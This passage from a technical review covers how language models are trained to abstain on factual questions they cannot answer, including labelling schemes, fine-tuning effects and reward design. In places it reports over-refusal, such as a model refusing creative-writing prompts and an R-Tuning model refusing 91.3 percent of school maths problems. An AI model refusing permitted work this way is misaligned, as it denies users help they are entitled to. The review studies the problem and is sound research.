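4. Build a third set of the same make-up whose labels reflect only general difficulty, for example whether most of a dozen other models answer correctly.
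5. Fine-tune the student on each set and compare the results at equal abstention rates, with separate scores for the questions on which the teacher's and student's labels differ.

The third set matters because a student might learn as much from labels based on general difficulty as from its own labels. In that case, developers could use the same labels for many models.

Some later experiments share part of this design. Becker and colleagues held the number of refusals fixed, and *GRAIT* held the ratio of unknown to known questions fixed, but both used only the model's own labels.

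### How much knowledge models share

Models tend to fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If each model had independently missed 70 percent of the questions, the expected number missed by all 37 would be about 0.02. Some of the 160 may have a mistake in the answer key, but it is unlikely that all of them do.

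Labels taken from one model can be wrong for another, even when the models share many failures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. But for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. So on about 8 percent of the questions, the best model was wrong and some other model was right, though sometimes by luck. Even the best model's labels would teach some of the others to withhold correct answers.

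A model closely related to the one being trained is probably the safest source of labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and among accurate models generally. Its main measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model knows something the other doesn't.

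### Predicting another model's errors

Researchers have also tested whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can. Kadavath and colleagues did this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pretrained on different data. They fine-tuned both models to predict A's results on TriviaQA, then did the same for B's results. Both models predicted A's results with an AUROC of 0.863, but B predicted its own results better than A did (0.872 versus 0.846). Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct.

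In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on MMLU with two larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When the predictors saw the target model's answer, Qwen was better at predicting whether either model was correct, presumably because it knows more of the answers. When they saw only the question, as a labeller would want, the two did about equally well (77.6 percent accuracy for Llama and 78.2 percent for Qwen). This tie is not very informative, because always predicting "correct" would have done at least as well. Llama3-70B gets 78.3 percent of MMLU right and Qwen2.5-72B gets 83.5 percent.

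Except in the ablations, each predictor learned from the target model's own graded answers. A developer can therefore use Mistral to extend LLaMA-2's labels to new questions, but only after someone grades a sample of LLaMA-2's answers. These results are not evidence that the two models can answer the same questions, so they don't support using Mistral's correct answers to label what LLaMA-2 knows.

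In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and tested it on answers from Phi-3-mini, which was not one of the eight. Its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers. But Qwen3-8B could read each answer and check it against its own knowledge, so it worked more like a grader without an answer key than like a set of labels taken from another model.

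Most evidence that models have special access to themselves comes from tasks other than judging correctness. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's after training on the same facts about Llama. The advantage held for simple tasks but not for longer outputs such as stories.

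Later researchers dispute what this means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts one group's argument that models are simply better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another test, in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The similarity explanation is again a reason to take labels from a teacher closely related to the student, but these experiments did not train any model to abstain.

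### Questions nobody can answer

People can label some questions correctly for every model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable questions with questions that have no known answer, and found 20 models considerably worse than people at recognising the limits of their knowledge. UnknownBench, which Becker and colleagues used, creates unanswerable questions by assuming false relations between real things, inventing concepts, or replacing nouns in Natural Questions with made-up ones. Abstaining is a safe target for any student model on most of these unanswerable questions, although correcting the question is better when it has a false premise.

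The "answerable" label doesn't carry over in the same way, because it means that somebody can answer the question. A small model may not know who produced an obscure record.

A model can refuse many unanswerable questions yet rarely refuse questions whose answers it doesn't know. When Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on human-written replies, it refused between 44 and 57 percent of the unanswerable questions in UnknownBench's three parts. But it refused only 4 of 500 requests for biographies, and Wikipedia supported 36 percent of the claims in the biographies it wrote. When they removed the claims the model didn't know from the training replies and replaced some replies with refusals, the fine-tuned model refused 252 of the biography requests and between 64 and 79 percent of the unanswerable questions. So training based on the model's own knowledge also improved its handling of unanswerable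 questions. They didn't test whether training on unanswerable questions alone would help the model recognise what it doesn't know.

Human answerability labels can also cause a correct refusal to be scored as a mistake. In the part of UnknownBench built from Natural Questions, only 63 percent of the retrained model's refusals were for unanswerable questions, down from 68 percent. The benchmark counts the other refusals as false. But a model with four billion parameters can't answer many real Natural Questions items, so some of those refusals were probably right.

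Some human labels go out of date as new models are trained. *AbstentionBench* labels a FreshQA question unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest training cut-off among the tested models. That label can be wrong for a model trained after the change.

### Annotators who know the answer

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) makes the general objection to hand-assigned abstention labels that a human expert can't tell which examples will cause errors, because the cause of a machine's difficulty often isn't visible in the example. With factual questions, annotators tend to go by whether they know the answer or could look it up, and neither reliably shows what the model has stored.

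Annotators who write replies put their own knowledge into the targets. The pretrained version of Qwen3-4B could consistently recall 79.4 percent of the claims that required knowledge in the human-written replies that Becker and colleagues used. Most of the remaining claims may well be true, so checking the replies for accuracy wouldn't have caught them.

Annotators who compare replies can cause the same problem. Suppose a model names *Solo* by luck in one reply and says "I don't know" in another. An annotator who has seen the film will prefer the first reply, although the model might have named the wrong film in nine other attempts. An annotator who hasn't seen it may prefer any reply that confidently names a film.

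People are still useful for grading sampled answers, as an answer key would be. They should therefore be instructed to judge only whether each reply is correct, because the threshold determines whether the model should have answered.

### When to relabel

A developer can safely borrow abstentions for questions that no model could answer, such as those about invented people, if someone has checked that the names are invented. Labels for ordinary factual questions need to be checked against what the student knows. One way is to pick 400 questions at random from the borrowed dataset and label them for the student twice, sampling new answers each time. The two sets of labels will differ on some questions by chance, especially under a strict rule such as requiring ten correct answers out of ten. If the borrowed labels differ from each new set about as often as the new sets differ from each other,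 relabelling the whole dataset would gain little.

Which questions to relabel depends on whether the teacher's labels overstate or understate what the student knows. If the teacher knows more than the student, most of the wrong labels are on questions marked "known", so the developer can test the student on those and keep most of the "unknown" labels. If the teacher knows less or is more cautious, the developer needs to test the questions marked "unknown". Labels from a teacher in another model family can be wrong in both directions, in which case the developer has to test the student on every question. The same applies to labels collected with prompts in another language or from a model that had search results to read.

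A developer who relabels everything can still reuse the questions and the answer key, which usually take people the most work to produce. The share of abstentions will change with the new labels, so the developer should reset it deliberately. Otherwise, a comparison between the old and new labels will have the same confound as Cheng and colleagues' test.

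## How fine-tuning changes what the model knows

Developers measure known/unknown labels on the initial model, but users talk to the fine-tuned one. If training changes which questions the model can answer, some labels are out of date before anyone uses it. Four things can happen:

| Change in the model | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| A stored fact becomes easier to recall | An "unknown" label becomes false |
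| The model loses a fact or can no longer retrieve it | A "known" label becomes false |
| The model learns a fact from a training example | An "unknown" label becomes false, usually for the training question itself |
| The model becomes more or less ready to answer | The labels stay true, but a second measurement may suggest otherwise |

Recall has plenty of room to improve. The strongest models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* had encoded nearly all the facts in the benchmark but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly, and 11 to 12 percent even after reasoning. Learning new facts matters less for abstention data, because the target for an unknown question is an abstention. R-Tuning's main version is an exception, since it trains on the correct answer to every question.

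### Four levels of knowledge

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* has the most careful measurements of these changes. The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and short questions built from Wikidata facts. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question, and sorted the questions into four levels:

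| Level | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The greedy answer is right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | The greedy answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sample is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
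| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then built training sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown questions but keeping the size and the mix of question types fixed. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. When its score on held-out questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to the score. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and including the unknown ones lowered its score.

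Let K be the number of known examples the model has learned and U the number of unknown ones, both as shares of the training set. Across all the training sets and stages, test accuracy in percent roughly followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set was associated with a loss of about 0.8 points. On seven types of question absent from the training data, the coefficients were 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. So learning unknown facts of one type, such as where obscure places are located, made the model slightly worse at answering other questions, such as who founded something.

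In another experiment, each training set came from a single level. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point, then after 50 passes:

| Training questions | All test questions | Highly known | Maybe known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
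| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model missed 44 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly with every prompt. A "known" label on any of the missed questions would be false for the final model. Stopping training early prevented nearly all of this loss.

Models trained on maybe-known facts were almost ten points more accurate on other maybe-known facts than models trained on highly known ones. Filtering the training data to keep only highly known questions loses this improvement.

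The "unknown" labels stayed mostly accurate after fine-tuning. The model answered at most 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions correctly, whatever the training set. This result supports only labels this strict, because a looser rule also counts weakly known and some maybe-known questions as unknown, and the fine-tuned model answered many of those correctly. The study covers a single model and doesn't separate facts the model lost from facts it still held but could no longer produce.

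### Lost facts or a habit of guessing

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Guy Kaplan and colleagues, repeats the experiment on newer models and tries to find the cause. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on held-out highly known facts peaked at 93 percent and then fell by about 15 points. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96 percent.

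One experiment tested for interference between facts by teaching the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and by 2.1 with the identifiers. It fell by 7.2 points with names that had one random part and by 3.8 with names that had two. With a million invented places, accuracy fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most four with the identifiers.

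Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of guessing would do the same damage whatever the names looked like, but a model could learn to guess about things that look like serial numbers without also guessing about things that look like cities. Their measurements of activations are better evidence. The model's internal representations of real places drifted about twice as far with realistic names as with identifiers. But they allow that the model may still store some of the "forgotten" facts, with only its ability to retrieve them damaged.

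The same training run can make some facts easier to recall and others harder. Before training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the model answered 82.0 percent of held-out factual questions correctly. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ended at 79.5 percent, 7.4 points below the peak across the runs. It ended at 86.0 percent when only the attention layers were trained, a method that prevented almost all learning of new facts in the earlier experiment. It ended at 85.2 percent when the model was penalized for drifting from the output probabilities of an early copy of itself. Either method should also keep more "known" labels true than ordinary fine-tuning does.

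### What a model says when it doesn't know

Training can change a model's replies to questions it can't answer without changing what it knows. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Katie Kang and colleagues propose a simple account of how. A model can't predict the particular target for an unfamiliar training question, but it can still lower its loss by learning what such targets usually look like. The best reply that ignores the question is

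P = argmin Σᵢ loss(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples and sᵢ is the target for each. In supervised fine-tuning, P is just the mix of targets in those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 2 7B were fine-tuned on different MMLU training sets. In one set, the correct letters for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of letters it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions. Both models answered familiar questions normally.

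One TriviaQA experiment compared three training sets. The first had correct answers throughout, the second had "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, and the third had the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random. As questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set gave more wrong answers, and the model trained on the second abstained more. The model trained on the third abstained equally often regardless of familiarity. Since the second and third sets had the same number of "I don't know" targets, the difference between those two models came from which questions had them.

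The pattern also appeared with reinforcement learning. When a correct answer earned 2 points and either a wrong answer or an abstention earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When an abstention earned 0, it abstained. Reward models, which score replies, had a similar fallback. One trained on graded biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5 scored unfamiliar material far too high, but one trained on Llama 2's own graded writing did not, presumably because the subjects Llama 2 didn't know mostly came with low scores. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53 percent of claims in biographies and 54 percent in plot summaries were true, compared with 64 and 80 percent with the second.

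Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the account explains little about questions a model half knows. The account also implies that training a model to abstain on one question can make it abstain on questions well beyond that one. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that answer from retrieved documents as well as memory, including a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with a method called Trust-Align. That model's correct abstentions rose from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions, and its answer accuracy fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent. *DeclineCraft* concludes that the training moved models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it. This may be a harsh test, because the setting differed from the one Trust-Align was designed for.

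A model can also refuse far more often without losing the ability to give correct answers. Becker and colleagues tested successive public versions of OLMo 3 7B on 500 biographies. The model refused 9 after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning. It made 4,638 supported claims after supervised fine-tuning, 5,230 after preference training and 4,860 after reinforcement learning.

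### Fitting the answers to the model

Becker and colleagues try to prevent much of the problem by keeping unknown facts out of the training answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works on chat replies, where one answer may contain a dozen facts:

1. A stronger model splits a human-written reply into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the pretrained model answers each one twice.
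3. A claim is known if at least two questions draw an answer that supports it and at most two draw one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model removes the unknown claims and rewrites the reply, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

They compared it with three cheaper or simpler methods. FLAME uses the model's own replies as targets, on the assumption that a model mostly writes what it knows. Evidence Rewrite checks those replies against Wikipedia. UNIT removes claims from the human-written replies if the model gives them a low probability. For Qwen3-4B, the 500 biographies came out as follows:

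| Training replies | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME didn't help, because the model's own replies include claims it made up. UNIT seems to offer the best trade-off. From these figures, it removed roughly 2,900 unsupported claims and only 18 supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed about 4,100 more unsupported claims than UNIT, but also 2,500 more supported ones, which is worthwhile if the harm of a false claim is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a true one.

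Most of the missing claims were lost when the model refused to answer, and Becker and colleagues found that almost all of these refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated. But the model also refused where caution made no sense, rejecting 30 of 541 prompts on a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing. The researchers measured the claims only on the pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show which of them the fine-tuned model could still recall.

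### CRaFT's trial run

Zhu and colleagues try to predict how the labels will change. They argue that fine-tuning makes some unknown questions answerable while the training data still say "I don't know", and call this a dynamic conflict. CRaFT, which also filters questions by certainty, looks for such questions with a short trial:

1. Measure the initial model's correctness on every question. For MMLU this is the probability of the correct option, and for TriviaQA the share of ten sampled answers that are right.
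2. Fine-tune a copy on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers almost perfectly, with their correct answers.
3. Measure the copy's correctness in the same way.
4. Drop the unknown questions on which correctness rose.
5. Discard the copy, and fine-tune the initial model on the remaining data.

The change in step 4 should be

Δμ = μ(trial copy) − μ(initial model),

where μ is correctness. The printed formula instead subtracts the initial model's certainty from the copy's correctness, but the text and appendix describe the version above. The paper is also inconsistent about ties. A caption drops only questions that rose, while the printed algorithm also drops those that stayed the same. On TriviaQA that would throw out every question the model got wrong all twenty times, the clearest unknowns in the dataset.

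LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's correctness rose on 69 percent (3,571 of 5,175) of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5. Zhu and colleagues take this to confirm dynamic conflict. On TriviaQA, the figure was only 12 percent of 42,457 questions in trials with 200 to 3,000 examples, and 23 percent with 8,000.

The MMLU figure counts any rise, however small. If the probability of the correct option goes from 0.04 to 0.05 because the model is slightly less sure of a wrong one, the question counts as improved even though the model's answer is the same. This seems to have happened a lot, because correctness rose on only 13 percent of the questions where it started at 0.5 or above. Low probabilities rose while high ones mostly didn't, as we would expect if the trial had just made the model less sure of everything. The 3,571 questions are also a quarter of the dataset, whereas ordinary fine-tuning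 on 5,000 questions raised the model's MMLU accuracy by less than three points.

On TriviaQA, the number of correct answers in ten new samples can differ from the number in the first ten by chance. Without any training, a model with a true accuracy of 0.1 on a question would get a higher second count 34 percent of the time. At a true accuracy of 0.3, the second count would be higher 47 percent of the time if the first was below five. If the model had zero accuracy on two thirds of the weak questions and an accuracy of 0.1 on the rest, about 11 percent would appear to improve without training, which is nearly the whole effect in the smaller trials. The jump to 23 percent with 8,000 examples is better evidence of a real change, since the sampling noise should be about the same as in those trials.

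The missing control is to measure the unchanged model twice and count the questions on which its score rises. On MMLU, the same prompt gives the same probabilities, so the second measurement should use different solved examples or a different order of options. A researcher could also count only the questions where the model's chosen answer changes from wrong to correct.

The full method did better than plain correctness labels on every test. These are Truthful Helpfulness Scores, multiplied by 100:

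| Model and test | Plain labels | Certainty filter only | Trial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 11.3 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 11.1 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 19.7 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Natural Questions | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 20.4 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 12.2 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
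| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | −0.1 | −5.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

With LLaMA2-7B, at least one of the simpler versions beat the full method on both multiple-choice tests. The trial on its own usually raised scores by less than three points, and it lowered LLaMA3-8B's score on ARC-Challenge by almost six points. The combination gave LLaMA3-8B large gains that can't be attributed to either part alone.

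Those gains probably do not come from reducing needless refusal. On MMLU, LLaMA3-8B refused 14.5 percent of questions with plain labels and 37.1 percent with the full method. Correct answers fell from 63.9 to 53.3 percent and wrong ones from 21.6 to 9.6 percent. The full method makes the model more cautious, which is a reasonable tradeoff if a wrong answer does about as much harm as a correct answer does good.

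A shortage of unknown questions may partly explain this. If the cut-off for "unknown" was 0.5, the trial left at most 1,604 unknown MMLU questions, but the recipe requires 4,000 refusals. Either the cut-off was higher, so that the model learned to refuse questions it usually got right, or questions were repeated, or the mix of answers and refusals changed. Any of these would change the comparison with plain labels.

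The TriviaQA result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the trial fine-tuning partly serves to filter out borderline questions. Dropping questions whose count of correct answers rises removes many that the model sometimes gets right and none that it never gets right. Someone could test this by measuring the model twice without the trial fine-tuning and dropping the questions whose count rises between measurements. The trial also imitates the real training imperfectly, because it trains only on answers, while four-fifths of the real training data are refusals.

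### Measuring again between rounds

A more direct approach is to fine-tune the model, measure what it now knows, relabel the questions and fine-tune again. Yang and colleagues allow for this by defining alignment as a series of model versions, each of which supplies the labels for the next. They note that Llama 2-Chat went through five versions, but their own experiments cover only one step. Later work, such as An and Xu's, still uses the model before fine-tuning to define which test questions are known and unknown.

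Relabeling takes a lot of computation because every round repeats all the sampling. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 170 answers per question, which came to more than 15 million for their whole dataset. A developer could first remeasure a random thousand questions and relabel the rest only if the results had changed by more than chance would explain.

Repeated relabelling will never settle completely, because questions near the threshold change label by chance even when the model stays the same. It is sensible to stop when the labels from two successive models differ about as often as the labels from two measurements of one model.

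Relabelling is riskier once the model has learned to abstain. The usual grader checks for the reference answer, so it marks "I don't know" wrong. The question then gets an "unknown" label, and the next round trains the model to abstain on it again. Cheng and colleagues' supervised model abstained on more than two in five of the known test questions. If a developer used that model to label similar new questions, the known questions it abstained on would all get the "unknown" label, and each round could make the next model abstain more. Even occasional abstentions matter if the rule requires ten correct answers out of ten, because a model that knows the answer but abstains one time in ten passes only 35 percent of the time.

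A partial remedy is to run a second pass that requires the model to answer the questions it refused, as Pan and colleagues do for their Refusal Index. For relabelling, it would be better to record a second refusal as missing data than as a wrong answer. If many answers are missing, the developer could train a parallel copy of the model on answers alone and measure that instead. The copy would share most of the gains in recall without having learned to abstain, but measuring it wouldn't show what the abstention training had changed.

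Another option is to fine-tune the model to answer first and add abstention afterwards. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this with models that read images as well as text. Its method is designed to maximise correct abstentions while limiting how many of the fine-tuned model's correct answers are lost. For factual questions, labelling after the answer training would identify facts that had become easier to recall. R-Tuning's labels came from the pretrained model and apparently missed such facts on ParaRel.

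Other kinds of refusal training can also disturb the result. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. The models kept their ability to answer factual questions when the safety training came second, but lost much of it when the safety training came first. A developer who labels questions on a safety-trained model should therefore check whether it can still answer them after abstention training.

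## Reinforcement learning without fixed labels

Fixed labels go out of date because the developer measures what the model knows before training changes it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because nobody has to decide in advance whether the model knows the answer to a question. The developer supplies questions and reference answers. The model writes its own replies, a grader scores each one according to whether it is correct, wrong or an abstention, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

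### Comparing replies to the same question

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to each question, often eight, and compares them with each other. If reply i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

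Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Two groups of eight then work out as follows:

| Replies in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | −0.75 | 0.43 | | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstaining | 0.25 | 0.83 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |

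An abstention earns 0, so it has a positive advantage when the group's mean reward is below 0, which happens exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The group therefore works like a known/unknown label with a threshold of one half, recomputed from the model's current replies each time the question comes up. If the model improves at recalling the fact until correct answers outnumber wrong ones, training on the same question starts to discourage abstention.

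One group of eight replies is still a noisy measurement. If a model attempts an answer in six of them and each attempt has a 70 percent chance of being right, wrong answers outnumber correct ones in 7 percent of groups. A misleading group affects only one update, whereas a fixed label with the same error would stay wrong throughout training. But some training runs, such as the one in *KARL*, go through the data only once, so any correction has to come from similar questions.

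Abstaining needs a separate reward. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores −1, all eight replies in the first group score the same and the model learns nothing from them. In the second group, the wrong answers and the abstentions both have an advantage of −1, so training suppresses them equally. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this binary reward in *TruthRL*, and it soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

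### Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

In an earlier method, Xu and colleagues, who also proposed the reliability score, used labels to train a reward model. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 2 Chat 7B and built preference pairs from them. If every answer was correct, they ranked an answer above a refusal. If none was correct, they ranked a refusal above a wrong answer. If the results were mixed, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. For questions without a reference answer, they used agreement between the samples instead of correctness. They trained the reward model on these pairs and then trained the language model to earn high scores from it.

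On arithmetic problems, wrong answers fell from 59.4 to 11.9 percent, and correct ones from 36.1 to 31.9 percent. The researchers also trained a model directly on rewards of 1, 0 and −1, using proximal policy optimisation, which doesn't compare replies within a group. That model gave 32.4 percent wrong and 27.6 percent correct answers, so in 2024 the three-way reward looked weaker.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues combined the three-way reward with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the answers. Each cell gives the average percentage of correct answers, then of wrong ones:

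| Training | Llama, from memory | Llama, with documents | Qwen, from memory | Qwen, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1, 53.1 | 37.7, 54.1 | 22.7, 61.4 | 38.6, 46.5 |
| Supervised, reference answers only | 24.8, 75.2 | 41.1, 58.9 | 21.3, 78.7 | 40.9, 59.1 |
| Supervised, fixed labels (R-Tuning) | 19.9, 33.5 | 40.1, 48.8 | 9.8, 11.3 | 37.7, 35.6 |
| Knowledge feedback | 24.9, 34.7 | 37.0, 35.4 | 16.5, 39.1 | 31.3, 18.7 |
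| Reward of 1 or −1 | 36.7, 63.3 | 52.2, 47.7 | 28.6, 70.6 | 47.9, 50.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0, 20.5 | 44.4, 18.8 | 18.6, 12.9 | 37.6, 14.6 |

In the paper's headline result, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG with documents fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent, and its correct answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent. Without documents, correct answers fell slightly and wrong answers fell very sharply. TruthRL did better than fixed labels in most columns of the results table. When Qwen answered without documents, fixed labels produced slightly fewer wrong answers but only about half as many correct ones.

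A difference in thresholds also affects the comparison between fixed and renewed labels. The R-Tuning baseline counted a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. A question that the model answers correctly 1 percent of the time would therefore have a 92 percent chance of counting as known, while TruthRL's reward has a threshold of one half. Fixed labels with the same threshold would have made the comparison fairer.

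The trained models still answer too often on MuSiQue, the hardest test. All four TruthRL models gave more wrong answers than correct ones there, so they would have earned a higher reward by abstaining on every question.

The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training was much larger outside factual questions. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model refused 91.3 percent and solved 2.4 percent. The TruthRL model refused 2.7 percent and solved 84.6 percent, slightly more than the untrained model's 83.0 percent.

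Wei and colleagues tried adding fixed labels to the three-way reward. If a question had been labelled unknown based on the 256 samples, an abstention earned 1 and any other reply earned −1. The average score, correct answers minus wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that aren't updated as the model's knowledge changes, and the advantage formula supports this explanation. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether abstaining earns 0 or 1. The fixed label therefore changes the advantages only when the group contains a correct answer, which it then penalises.

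They also tested preference training on fixed pairs, which scored −10.1. When they rebuilt the pairs between rounds, the score rose to 12.6 in the third round and fell to −2.0 in the fourth. Relabelling helped, but not reliably, and the score never reached that of continuous training.

### The threshold in the reward

A developer who uses a three-way reward still chooses a threshold, even without writing one down. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, then attempting a question is worth 2p − 1 on average, where p is the chance of being right. Abstaining pays when

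p < (1 + a)/2.

Wei and colleagues tried −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for a, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained on 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent of the questions and was wrong on 26.9, 19.4 and 15.8 percent. They recommend 0 because it gave the best score, but that score gives no credit for abstentions. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

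Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the abstention reward for two smaller models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The cells give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
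|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1, 50.8, 0.0 | 60.6, 39.3, 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4, 46.4, 7.0 | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0, 6.0, 78.0 | 55.7, 27.0, 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0, 0.0, 100.0 | 48.0, 10.3, 41.0 |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8 percent of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5 percent. Granite went from rarely abstaining to mostly abstaining as the threshold rose past its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy was above all four thresholds, and it never switched to mostly abstaining. A reward that works for one model can therefore make another abstain on most questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of up to five points, but the changes in Granite are far larger than that.

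Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, so there were practically no abstentions to reward, and it abstained on none afterwards. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on data that contained abstentions. With an abstention reward of −0.5, the model that was first fine-tuned on randomly placed "I don't know" targets answered 35.0 percent of problems correctly and 26.0 percent incorrectly, while the one first fine-tuned on R-Tuning labels answered 21.3 percent correctly and 33.7 percent incorrectly. About 30 percent of the targets were abstentions in the random version and about 60 percent in the R-Tuning version, which the researchers think explains the gap. Because the share of abstentions differed as well as their placement, the results don't establish that random labels are better.

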